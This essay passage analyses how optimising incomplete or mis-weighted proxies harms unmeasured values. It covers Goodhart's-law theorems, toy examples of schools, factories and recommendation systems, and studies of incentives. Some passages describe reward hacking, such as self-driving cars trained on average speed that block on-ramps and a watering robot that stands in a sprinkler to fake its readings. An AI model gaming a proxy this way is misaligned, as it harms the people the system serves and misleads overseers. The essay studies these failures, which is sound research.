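This order depends on two people negotiating. The applicant would refuse an early proposal that helped the employer at her expense, so only proposals that help both survive. Nobody at the music school negotiates for music, so the head picks whichever change raises the score most, even if changes that harm nothing are easy to find. The post's argument works for values defended by someone with some power to refuse, which amounts to the protection described earlier.

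The post's larger application is to humanity's ultimate values and competitiveness, meaning success in things like war, politics and profit. It predicts that both will improve at first, and that further gains in competitiveness will then reduce how well those values are met. Ozzie Gooen asked in a reply why competitiveness should win. The existence of a frontier doesn't answer that, because a system can move along it in either direction. With an incomplete objective, the direction is easier to explain, because only the measured variables are being optimised.

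Other replies questioned whether people can tell that they are on a frontier. One suggested that two criteria may seem to conflict only because everyone is ignoring a third that could still improve. Another pointed out that people with limited information often don't know where the frontier is. For example, a head teacher who wrongly believes her timetable has no slack will start cutting music too soon.

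The frontier can also move, for example when technology improves. JustinShovelain expects the same pattern to hold as long as a system approaches the frontier much faster than the frontier recedes. Suppose the music school, at 20, 20 and 60, receives ten more units of teaching every year. If the head needs more than a year to put ten units to use, she always has idle time and doesn't need to take any from music. If she can use them within a term, she soon reaches the frontier again and considers taking time from music.

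When resources grow, measured and unmeasured subjects could both gain again, but the score gives the head no reason to spend any of the increase on the unmeasured ones. Suppose she has already cut music to nothing when 20 extra units arrive. She will put ten into reading and ten into mathematics, although the first unit of music would be worth 1 to the pupils and another unit of reading only 0.07.

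## How much is lost if the optimiser never stops

If nothing stops the head of the music school, she ends up giving 50 units each to reading and mathematics and none to music, whether she takes time from mathematics first or from music first. The order of the phases affects how the pupils fare along the way. Their final loss depends mainly on how low an unmeasured variable can go and how much people mind it being that low.

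### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems rely on a more exact version of the model described earlier. A state *s* lists the level of every attribute. Its true value *U*(*s*) is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and strictly increasing in each attribute. A state is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its lower bound, where the constraint function *C* is also continuous and strictly increasing. For the music school, *C* is the total teaching time minus 100, and every lower bound is zero.

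The Alignment Newsletter, edited by Rohin Shah, suggests thinking of the constraint as one fixed resource, such as money, that every attribute needs.

The proxy is also continuous, and it strictly increases in each attribute it counts. The robot moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume what they call complete optimisation, which means that the robot gets arbitrarily close to the proxy's highest feasible value or, if there is none, increases the proxy without bound. This assumption excludes robots that stop at a good score and robots whose owners switch them off.

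An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that it assumes a machine that can do any task, whereas engineers build a system for a specific task and test its objective before they use it. This objection is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts about a particular product. They describe the eventual result of optimisation that never stops, and a weak optimiser may make very little progress towards it.

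### Where the unmeasured attributes end

If the robot settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound there (Theorem 1, given earlier). Otherwise the robot could still raise its score by slightly lowering an unmeasured attribute and raising a measured one. This is always possible because *C* is strictly increasing, so lowering the unmeasured attribute makes some room, and continuous, so a small enough increase in the measured one fits into that room.

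The proof doesn't use true value, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that people don't value at all. Suppose officials care about *x* but score *y* because the two have risen and fallen together. If both need the same resource, maximising *y* drives *x* to its lower bound, however strong the past correlation was.

The theorem requires a final state, which may not exist. If the resources needed for each further unit of a measured attribute shrink fast enough, the robot can keep raising that attribute forever with a finite supply.

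### When the loss can be as large as anyone likes

Theorem 2 connects the final loss to whether a particular set of states is compact. For a chosen threshold *u*, the set contains every state that satisfies *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and has a true value of at least *u*, even if the state violates the lower bounds. The set is compact if it includes its own edge and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as meaning that too large a change in any direction makes the world "either infeasible or undesirable".

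The theorem is that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the collection is compact for every standard *u*. The second is that, for every *u*, every proxy of the kind described and every unmeasured attribute *k*, there is some level *B* such that if the lower bound of *k* is below *B*, complete optimisation eventually brings true value down to *u* or less.

Compactness leads to this because a continuous function on a compact set has a highest value, so one of the states that meet the standard *u* has the best proxy score among them. If attribute *k* can go lower than it is in that state, the robot can lower it a little, raise a measured attribute and get a better score. No state that meets the standard scores that well, so the new state must fall short of the standard, and so must every state that scores at least as well. A robot that keeps approaching the highest feasible score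 ends up in one of these states.

The essential variable in the earlier logarithmic example fits the theorem. With almost 50 of the 100 units each, the two measured variables together contribute about 7.8 to true value. True value therefore ends below zero if the third variable's contribution can fall below −7.8, which happens when it has less than about 0.0004 units. For true value to end below −100, that contribution would have to be able to fall below −107.8.

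So the theorem fixes the standard first and then requires a low enough bound. In any one world with fixed lower bounds, the loss is limited, because true value can't fall below what it is when every attribute is at its lower bound. The phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility" in the paper's abstract is correct only for a series of worlds with lower and lower bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low enough bound as one of the theorem's two key criteria. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement containing an earlier version of the proofs, named only compactness for the same theorem.

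When compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can always construct a proxy that a robot could maximise while true value keeps returning to at least some fixed level. Neth gives a simple case in which two features *x* and *y* must satisfy *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. Each unit of *x* that the optimiser gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which adds twice as much true value as the lost unit of *x* did. Maximising the proxy therefore also maximises true value, however low *x* can go.

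Another of the NeurIPS reviewers thought that the theorem came close to restating its own assumption. In the reviewer's paraphrase, moving arbitrarily far must ruin value unless it is possible to move arbitrarily far without ruining it. I­t is true that the proof is short and the result unsurprising once stated, but the theorem does identify the property to check. Proposition 1 then gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

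- True value and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, so the cost of more music doesn't depend on how much reading there is.
- Each attribute's sensitivity (its marginal true value per unit of resource) never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.
- Each further unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed minimum.

Under these conditions, each further cut to an unmeasured attribute matters to people at least as much as the one before, per unit of resource it frees. That resource goes to measured attributes, where further increases matter less and less. Eventually each exchange loses more than it gains, and the losses add up without limit.

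These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The logarithmic example breaks the third, because raising a logarithm by one unit takes almost no resources when the variable is nearly exhausted. The example is still compact because no variable can contribute more than the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, so if one falls far enough, the others can't make up for it.

### The recommendation example

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, where the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only the sum of advertising revenue and engagement quality ends with both at about 7.07 and with content diversity and community well-being at zero, for a total of 14.14. Any other pair of measured attributes gives the same total. With only one measured attribute the total is 10, and with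 three it is 17.32.

Whether optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than at the start depends on the starting values, although the paper reports that optimising any of the pairs does so "because this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2". If revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, the total is 16 and optimisation lowers it by 1.86. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 5 each, the total is 12 and optimisation raises it by 2.14, although it still removes all the diversity and well-being.

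The example also doesn't allow unlimited losses. In a sum of squares, −3 takes as many resources as 3, because both squares are 9. Even if well-being could fall to −10, the system would have to use resources to push it below zero, which would lower its score. The system therefore stops reducing well-being at zero, and true value ends at 14.14 however low the bounds are.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they require *C* to be strictly increasing, and a sum of squares isn't strictly increasing when attributes are negative. If the attributes can't be negative, *C* meets the requirement, but then the lower bounds are zero, which isn't low enough to guarantee a loss from every starting point.

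A small change to the constraint makes the theorem apply. Suppose an attribute above zero still costs its square, but each unit below zero frees one unit of budget. The final state then depends on how low diversity and well-being can go:

| Lower bound of diversity and well-being | Final proxy score | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| −1 | 14.28 | 12.28 |
| −10 | 15.49 | −4.51 |
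| −50 | 20.00 | −80.00 |

If zero well-being means that nobody gets anything from the community, a negative level means that its members harm one another. Under the original constraint, the recommendation system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero, but under the changed one it keeps lowering well-being because hostility frees attention or space for advertising. The size of the final loss depends on which constraint fits the real system, and that can't be determined from Theorem 2.

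### Conditions that allow limited losses

The first of Neth's two objections to using compactness to explain why proxies fail concerns the lower bounds. In his example of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone ended at a total of about 4.25, which is worse than starting with both features at 3 but better than starting with both at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why optimising the proxy makes things worse in one and better in the other.

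Optimising from (2, 2) narrowly avoids a loss because beauty stops at zero. If beauty could fall to −0.3, the final total would be about 3.96, which is lower than at the start. Below that, each further unit of lost beauty reduces true value by nearly a full unit, because happiness can never exceed 4.32. Forecasting the loss therefore requires a good estimate of the lower bound, and someone who hasn't measured a variable may have little idea how low it can go.

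Neth's second objection is that compactness excludes every true value function that is bounded below, meaning one that never falls below some number. Every state meets a standard set at that number. Lowering an attribute never breaks the constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, so the set of states that satisfy both the standard and the constraint is unbounded, and therefore not compact.

But proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes the total of happiness and beauty through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)), which squeezes every total to between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The start at (3, 3) is now worth 0.998, and the final state 0.986. Optimisation still makes the world worse, even though compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

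A loss can be severe even when it is bounded. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep true reward between −1 and 1 and call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two reference points. The upper point is roughly what people have before the system does anything useful. For a company that runs an electricity grid, it is the value of the grid under its current human managers. The lower point is what people could expect from a very capable system that maximises a function unrelated to their wishes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also derives results about catastrophic proxies when both the feasible states and human value are bounded.

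Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. One, **Minimal Balance**, holds if every best feasible state has at least one unmeasured feature above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy drives all the unmeasured features to their lower bounds, so it can't reach a best state. To make the condition plausible, Neth imagines the features as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A fair bargain would be unlikely to leave every unrepresented party with nothing.

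The condition can fail when increasing an unmeasured feature uses a great deal of the budget. Neth changes the budget to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, makes true value *x* + 2*y*, and leaves *x* unmeasured. The first unit of *x* now uses eight times as much of the budget as the first unit of *y*, and the best state has no *x*. Maximising *y* therefore does no harm, even though compactness holds.

Minimal Balance guarantees only that the optimiser does not reach the best state. In the happiness and beauty example, where the best state has both at 3.32, the condition holds even when optimisation improves on the start, as it does from (2, 2). **Actual Balance** holds if some unmeasured feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

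Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers now have some significance, the department may gain by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. Actual Balance holds if no number of minimally significant papers would be as good as what the department produces today.

The start at (3, 3) meets this condition because the best state without beauty has a total of only 4.25. A start with happiness at 4.2 and beauty at 0.1 also meets it, with a total of 4.3, so Actual Balance doesn't require a balanced world, despite its name. The condition guarantees only that there will be some loss, which is just 0.05 from this second start.

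In another respect, the condition is stricter than it needs to be. The recommendation system that starts with a total of 16 could reach 17.32 with no community well-being and about 5.77 of each of the other three attributes. It could reach the same total with no diversity instead. The start therefore isn't better than every state without well-being, or every state without diversity, so Actual Balance fails. Optimisation still lowers the total to 14.14, because it removes both attributes.

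The gap widens as the number of attributes grows. With 100 attributes under the same sum-of-squares limit, the best total is 100, and the best total without one given attribute is 99.5. Actual Balance would therefore require a start above 99.5, even though a proxy that counts half the attributes does harm from any start above 70.7. For harm, it is enough that the start is better than every feasible state in which all the unmeasured features are at their lower bounds, which is a weaker condition. Actual Balance is most plausible when one of the unmeasured features is something nobody can do without, such as food.

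Both of Neth's conditions need less information about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. Someone who doubts that value comes in units can therefore accept either.

### Two measures of loss

Measuring the size of a loss does require units. Neth defines two quantities, where *s*⁰ is the starting state and *s*\* is the state in which the proxy is highest:

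ideal proxy loss = (highest feasible true value) − *U*(*s*\*)

actual proxy loss = *U*(*s*⁰) − *U*(*s*\*)

Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive. A negative actual loss is a gain over the start. The examples so far give these figures, with small discrepancies from rounding:

| Example | Start | Best | End | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
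| Music school, with square roots | 15.75 | 17.32 | 14.14 | 3.18 | 1.60 |
| Happiness and beauty from (3, 3) | 6.00 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Happiness and beauty from (2, 2) | 4.00 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| Recommendation system from (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16.00 | 20.00 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 1.86 |

(The examples use different units, so only the two rows on happiness and beauty are comparable.)

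The ideal loss measures how much welfare it is worth giving up for a better objective. If the ministry could learn to assess music properly and write the pupils' true welfare into its formula, then by Neth's measure this would be worthwhile as long as it reduced their welfare by less than 3.18. The actual loss compares using the existing formula with leaving the school alone. In the world that starts at (2, 2), the proxy is better than doing nothing but much worse than the true objective.

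Both measures assume that the optimiser never stops. If the head reliably stopped at 40 units for each tested subject and 20 for music, the pupils would be only 0.20 short of the best outcome, and an expensive music assessment would be hard to justify.

### Unmeasured goods that help production

Everything that follows from Theorem 1 depends on the assumption that lowering an unmeasured attribute always frees something for the measured ones. The reviewer who thought Theorem 2 was close to a restatement also wrote that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work". These assumptions are wrong when an unmeasured good helps to produce a measured one.

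Suppose, for example, that a factory owner has 100 units of money to spend each week. The owner spends *h* units on the workers' health, through rest breaks, machine guards and a nurse, and the rest on materials. Output is the square root of *h* × (100 − *h*), so the factory makes nothing if the workers are too ill to work or have no materials. The owner maximises output and doesn't count health. True value is output plus half of *h*, because people also value health for its own sake.

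| Spending on health | Output | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| 72.4 | 44.7 | 80.9 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the owner starts at 80, he cuts health spending to 50 and stops, because further cuts would reduce output. The final loss is 5.9 compared with the best outcome and 5.0 compared with the start. If health had competed with output as Theorem 1 assumes, he would have cut health spending to zero.

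If he starts with health spending at 20, he raises it to 50, although he cares only about output, and true value rises from 50 to 75. Actual Balance holds at this start, since a factory that spends nothing on health is worth less than 50. Neth argues that optimisation leads to a loss when Actual Balance holds, but the argument relies on Theorem 1, which doesn't apply here.

In the model's terms, *C* isn't increasing in health when spending is below 50. A cut below that level leaves the owner with more money for materials but weaker workers to use them, and output falls. The factory also breaks Proposition 1's condition on separate costs, because a given level of output takes fewer materials when the workers are healthier.

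Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, concludes from the paper that an AI system will take any resources that an omitted attribute was using and use them elsewhere. This is too strong for productive goods, since the owner takes only what would raise output more in another use. The owner still leaves health below its best level, because he stops where another unit of health spending no longer raises output, even though the workers would still gain from more.

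How much health is left depends on how much it contributes to production. Suppose output is *h* to the power *a*, times (100 − *h*) to the power (1 − *a*), where *a* is between 0 and 1 and measures how important health is to production. The owner does best by spending 100*a* on health, which is 50 in the square-root case (*a* = 0.5) and 10 when *a* is 0.1. As *a* approaches zero, so does health spending, which gives the result in Theorem 1.

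The owner might need his workers' health less if he bought machines that do most of the work, or if he could replace an injured worker by the next morning. If injuries take ten years to appear and his bonus depends on this year's output, *a* is close to zero for the purposes of his score, even though the factory will eventually suffer. Retired workers' health adds nothing to output, so money for their clinic competes with money for materials from the start.

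## Objectives that count every value but weigh or measure it wrongly

If the ministry added music to its formula, the head of the music school would lower her score by cutting music, but she might still cut it too far. Suppose the formula gives reading and mathematics their correct weight of 1 and music a weight of *w*. One more unit of music then adds *w*/(2√*x*) to the score, so the score is highest when music gets *w*² times as much time as each other subject.

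| Weight of music in the formula | Reading and mathematics, each | Music | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.33 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.32 |
| 0.5 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 16.67 |
| 0.25 | 48.5 | 3.0 | 15.67 |
| 0.1 | 49.8 | 0.5 | 14.81 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 |

Counting music at half its worth avoids about four fifths of the loss from leaving it out. If music is counted at a quarter of its worth, the pupils end up slightly worse off than the 15.75 they started with. Most of the reduction in loss comes from diminishing returns, because the first units of music are worth so much that even a small weight keeps some of them. If every unit of music were worth 2 and every unit of the other subjects 1, a formula that credited music at 0.9 per unit would lead the head to abolish it, just as she would if music earned her no credit.

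An objective with the wrong weights can still produce two phases. Putting idle hours to use raises true value whatever the weights are. Once those hours run out, the wrong weight leads the head to keep moving time between subjects after this stops helping the pupils. Unlike the loss from cutting an unmeasured subject, this one appears in the ministry's figures, as a fall in music results.

### The worst point on the frontier

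*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* analyses how bad a proxy of this kind can be. In its model, researchers can guarantee that an AI system cares about every attribute people care about. True value is a continuous function that rises with each attribute. The system maximises another such function, called a tradeoff proxy, which may trade one attribute for another at a different rate.

A tradeoff proxy is always highest on the Pareto frontier, since anywhere else the system could raise its score by raising one attribute without lowering another. This doesn't determine where on the frontier the system ends up. The paper's Theorem 6.1 covers worlds in which the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit. In these worlds, for any level of true value below the best attainable, some tradeoff proxy will bring people to that level or lower, whatever method the optimiser uses and wherever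 it starts, if and only if some point on the frontier is that bad.

The "only if" half follows from the guarantee. For the other half, the proof constructs a surface that touches the set of feasible outcomes only at the bad frontier point. A proxy with this surface as a contour has its highest feasible value at that point.

The paper's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant, buying ingredients within a budget and preparing the meals. The number of meals served and customer satisfaction both matter, and the system has accurate data on each. Better ingredients mean fewer but more satisfying meals. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction completely. By the theorem, some tradeoff proxy is highest at that end, even though the proxy increases with satisfaction.

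To illustrate such a proxy with made-up numbers, let *m* be the number of meals and *s* the level of satisfaction, each as a share of its maximum, and suppose the budget requires *m*² + *s*² ≤ 1. The owner's true value is *m* + 3*s*, which can be at most about 3.16 within this budget. On the frontier, true value is lowest at *m* = 1 and *s* = 0, where it equals 1.

No weighted sum of the two attributes leads the system to that point, however little weight it gives satisfaction. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.1 lowers *m* by only 0.005, so even a proxy that weights meals ten times as heavily as satisfaction keeps satisfaction at about 0.1. The proxy *m* + *s*²/4 leads there because the same rise in satisfaction adds only 0.0025 to it, less than the loss in *m*. This proxy undervalues satisfaction most when there is least of it. A customer survey that barely distinguished bad food from inedible food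 might have the same effect.

With a flatter frontier, ordinary errors in the weights can be enough to eliminate a value entirely. The paper compares a true value of 2*a* + *b* with a proxy of *a* + 2*b*. If the limit is *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1, maximising the proxy still gives people 80 per cent of the best attainable value. If the limit is *a* + *b* ≤ 1, maximising the proxy reduces *a* to zero and people get half of the best attainable value. On a frontier with corners, a small error in the weights may cause no loss. In a two-state example in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the outcome stays at one corner until the angle between the proxy and the true reward passes a threshold, and then jumps to another.

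Optimising even the worst tradeoff proxy wouldn't close the restaurant, because serving no meals and satisfying nobody, which has a true value of 0, isn't on the frontier. A corollary gives a condition that a world must meet for some pair of true value and tradeoff proxy to lead to the worst feasible outcome. The world must contain an outcome compared with which every other outcome is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. The restaurant has no such outcome, because it could always serve the same food to fewer people or worse food to the same number. The paper illustrates a world that meets the condition with a rhombus, and calls such cases "not terribly natural".

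These results prove that harmful proxies exist, but the paper stresses that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies training might produce. A distribution that favours simplicity is the natural choice, since machine-learning models seem biased towards simple functions, but simplicity depends on the reference computer used to define it. Changing the computer can make the probability of any given function almost as large or small as one likes.

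The same paper also considers proxies that are right about almost every outcome. In its railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The proxy has the same values for the first three but assigns 1.0 to the crash, so the system causes it. The crash can happen without any gradual decline beforehand, and a larger budget wouldn't delay it, because causing it doesn't free resources for anything else.

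### Noise

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort failures by how the link between a score and a goal breaks. The simplest variant, which they call regressional, affects any inexact measure. Suppose a ministry picks the schools with the best test results, and each result is the school's true quality plus luck. The chosen schools will be partly good and partly lucky, so their true quality will tend to be lower than their results.

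When luck is normally distributed, the winning schools are still better than average, and stricter selection still picks better schools. The gap between score and quality grows, but there is no second phase. The ministry could detect this by testing the winners again, because their scores would drop even though the schools had not changed.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error and examine what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter. The goal can decline if very large errors are common enough.

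| True value | Error | Average true value of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |

Huge errors are far more common when errors follow a power law than when they follow a normal distribution. If the required score is far higher than true quality alone could produce, every candidate who passes does so because of a huge error. Such errors are as common among bad candidates as among good ones, so selection is no better than choosing at random. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

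This gives a rise and a fall without moving any resources. But independent errors can't bring the average below what it would be with no selection, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. So if optimisation leaves people worse off than choosing at random would, independent errors can't be the whole explanation.

The loss can be much larger when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the most extreme errors, and the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the goal falls to its minimum when large errors tend to go with low true values. In that case, the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, so the size of the errors no longer determines how bad the outcome will be.

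Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a benign case. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates shrinks to zero, but the goal keeps rising. An official who sees the correlation disappear therefore can't conclude that the measure has started to do harm.

In extraction, the error in the score depends on true value. When the ministry's formula omits music, the error is minus the value of music, so the error lies between −10 and 0. Maximising the score harms the pupils even though the error is never extreme. If the error were independent of true value, the highest possible score would also require the highest possible true value. The budget makes them dependent, because the timetables with the most reading and mathematics have the least music.

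### Measures that stop tracking the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when a relationship holds over the range people have observed but fails beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage well. Similarly, a simple curve fitted to data from ordinary conditions, where the terms it leaves out are small, may be inaccurate in conditions where those terms are large.

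El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a similar mistake. In their simulation, a user gradually comes to like whatever a recommendation algorithm shows, and the measure underestimates the strength of this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while another version scores 56,539 on the goal.

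Extremal failures can have two phases, with real improvement before the relationship between the score and the goal fails. When that happens depends on how far the system has moved from familiar conditions. Spare resources can postpone extraction but not this failure. The categories still overlap, because running out of idle hours also changes how the score relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by what happens to that relationship, and extraction can occur within more than one of their variants.

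In the causal variant, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills may raise their marks on two tests and weaken the correlation between them, without necessarily leaving anyone worse off. A teacher who changes the marks makes them useless as a guide to learning. The goal may stay level throughout, with no early gain or later loss. A second, independent test can distinguish this from extraction. Taking time from music to teach reading will improve results on another reading test, because the pupils read better, whereas changing the marks won't.

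The adversarial variant involves someone else with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant give the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the reward, which left more cobras than before. The harm could start with the first payment, with no initial period of benefit. An inspector could find cobras that nobody would have bred without the reward, whereas extraction would show up as a shortage of something else.

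The head teacher also responds to someone else's reward, so her cuts to music could count as adversarial in this sense. But she doesn't need to deceive anyone, because the ministry gets the reading and mathematics it asked for.

### Proxies that were correlated with the goal

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with true reward over the situations and actions this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a program trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

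In their traffic example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower. Faster traffic ordinarily means shorter commutes. But a program trained to maximise average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them on the ramps wait indefinitely. The proxy includes the waiting cars, but their speed stays at zero while their commutes keep getting longer.

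Because the correlation is positive, average true reward would rise at first if the program could make high-scoring situations slightly more common, in proportion to their scores. True reward falls when the program reaches situations that were rare or absent under the base policy, where the correlation no longer holds. Drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this behaviour would be a clear warning, but it wouldn't identify the cause, because a school without music is just as unfamiliar.

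The definition covers several causes. In the traffic example, the program takes road access from some drivers to speed up others. Laidlaw and colleagues also use a pandemic example, in which the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions, even though people care about it. In another of their examples, a robot that waters tomatoes gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, because a false reading there makes all the plants appear watered.

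The threshold for reward hacking is the same baseline that Neth uses for actual proxy loss. If the music school's original timetable is the base policy, a head who takes too much time from music hasn't hacked the score until the pupils are worse off than they were at the start, which happens when music is down to about 3.4 units.

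## Evidence from organisations that measure only some results

The head teacher in the earlier examples divides a fixed number of hours and cares only about the ministry's score. Employees can also decide how hard to work, and they weigh their pay against their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks includes both how hard the worker works and how the worker divides that effort among the tasks.

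### How pay for one task draws effort from another

In the model, effort has a private cost to the worker, who maximises pay minus that cost. Because not all work is unpleasant, people on a fixed wage still put some effort into each task and need a reward only for doing more.

Here is an invented case. A factory worker on a fixed wage puts 10 units of effort into quantity and 10 into quality. If *x* and *y* are the changes from those levels, let the private cost of the changes be

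½*x*² + ½*y*² + ½*xy*

The last term means that more effort on quantity makes each further unit of effort on quality more tiring. The employer can count output but can't see quality, so she pays α for each unit of effort on quantity. The worker then does best with *x* = 4α/3 and *y* = −2α/3.

| Pay per unit of quantity effort | Effort on quantity | Effort on quality | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
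| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |

The worker works harder overall, but half of the extra effort on quantity is taken from quality. This happens at any rate of pay above zero, so even weak incentives reduce effort on quality in the model. Letting the worker adjust over time doesn't create phases either. In a version that Holmstrom and Milgrom published in 1987, he can change his effort at every moment after seeing the results so far, but under the efficient contract he keeps it constant.

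The best rate of pay depends on what the employer loses in quality. If one more unit of quantity effort is worth *B*₁ to her and one more unit of quality effort is worth *B*₂, and output reflects effort exactly, she should pay

α = *B*₁ − ½*B*₂

where ½ is the quality effort she loses for each unit of quantity effort she gains. Suppose *B*₁ is 4. If quality is worth nothing to her, she should pay 4. If *B*₂ is 6 she should pay only 1, and if it is 8 she should pay nothing for output, even though she can measure output perfectly. Random error in the measure lowers the best rate further, because the worker then bears a risk and wants compensation for it. If the two tasks make each other easier, the minus sign becomes a plus and she should pay more than 4.

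The result is more extreme when the burden of work depends only on total effort. Any payment for the measured task, however small, then leads the worker to abandon the unmeasured one, since an hour there is just as burdensome and earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a building contractor. She can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if he puts no effort into these unmeasured qualities, and prove that a fixed wage is then the best of the linear contracts they study, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. On a fixed wage he willingly works a certain number of hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so he follows the homeowner's instructions.

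Contracts for home remodelling rarely reward punctual completion, while contracts for commercial buildings often do, perhaps because commercial buyers find it easier to specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff where they found individual sales hard to measure. These patterns suggest that employers fear losing unmeasured work, but they don't show how much employers would lose.

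To find out whether there were two phases, researchers need data on both the rewarded and the unrewarded results. Comparing one date before the reward with one after it can show that an unrewarded result got worse. It can't show two phases, because the decline may have begun on the first day or long after the easy improvements ran out.

### Factory workers and hidden defects

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment run between 2009 and 2012 with 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of the items and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who checked every item without the workers' knowledge and traced each defect to a worker.

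After a baseline period, each worker went through two rounds of six to eight hours. In one round, a letter offered a bonus for every unit above an hourly target that averaged 24 per cent above normal output. In the other, a letter only encouraged the worker to work hard. Half the workers, chosen at random, had the bonus round first.

Output rose by 9.4 per cent over the baseline with the encouraging letter and by 25.6 per cent with the bonus. The average defect rate, as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, was 0.9 per cent in the baseline, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. In a regression that compares each worker with their own record, the bonus raised the defect rate by 61 per cent over the baseline and by 72 per cent over the letter. Those percentages are harder to interpret than the averages because a quarter of the hourly records had no defects,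 so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They report that the size of this number made no difference to the results.

This is extraction, since workers gave up care to gain speed. It probably didn't hurt the factories much. If each item could have only one defect, a worker who normally made 100 items with 0.9 defects would make about 126 with 2.0 under the bonus. Before counting the bonus, the employer would lose only if each extra defect cost as much as about 23 items were worth. That seems unlikely for a wall clock, but more plausible for a burglar alarm.

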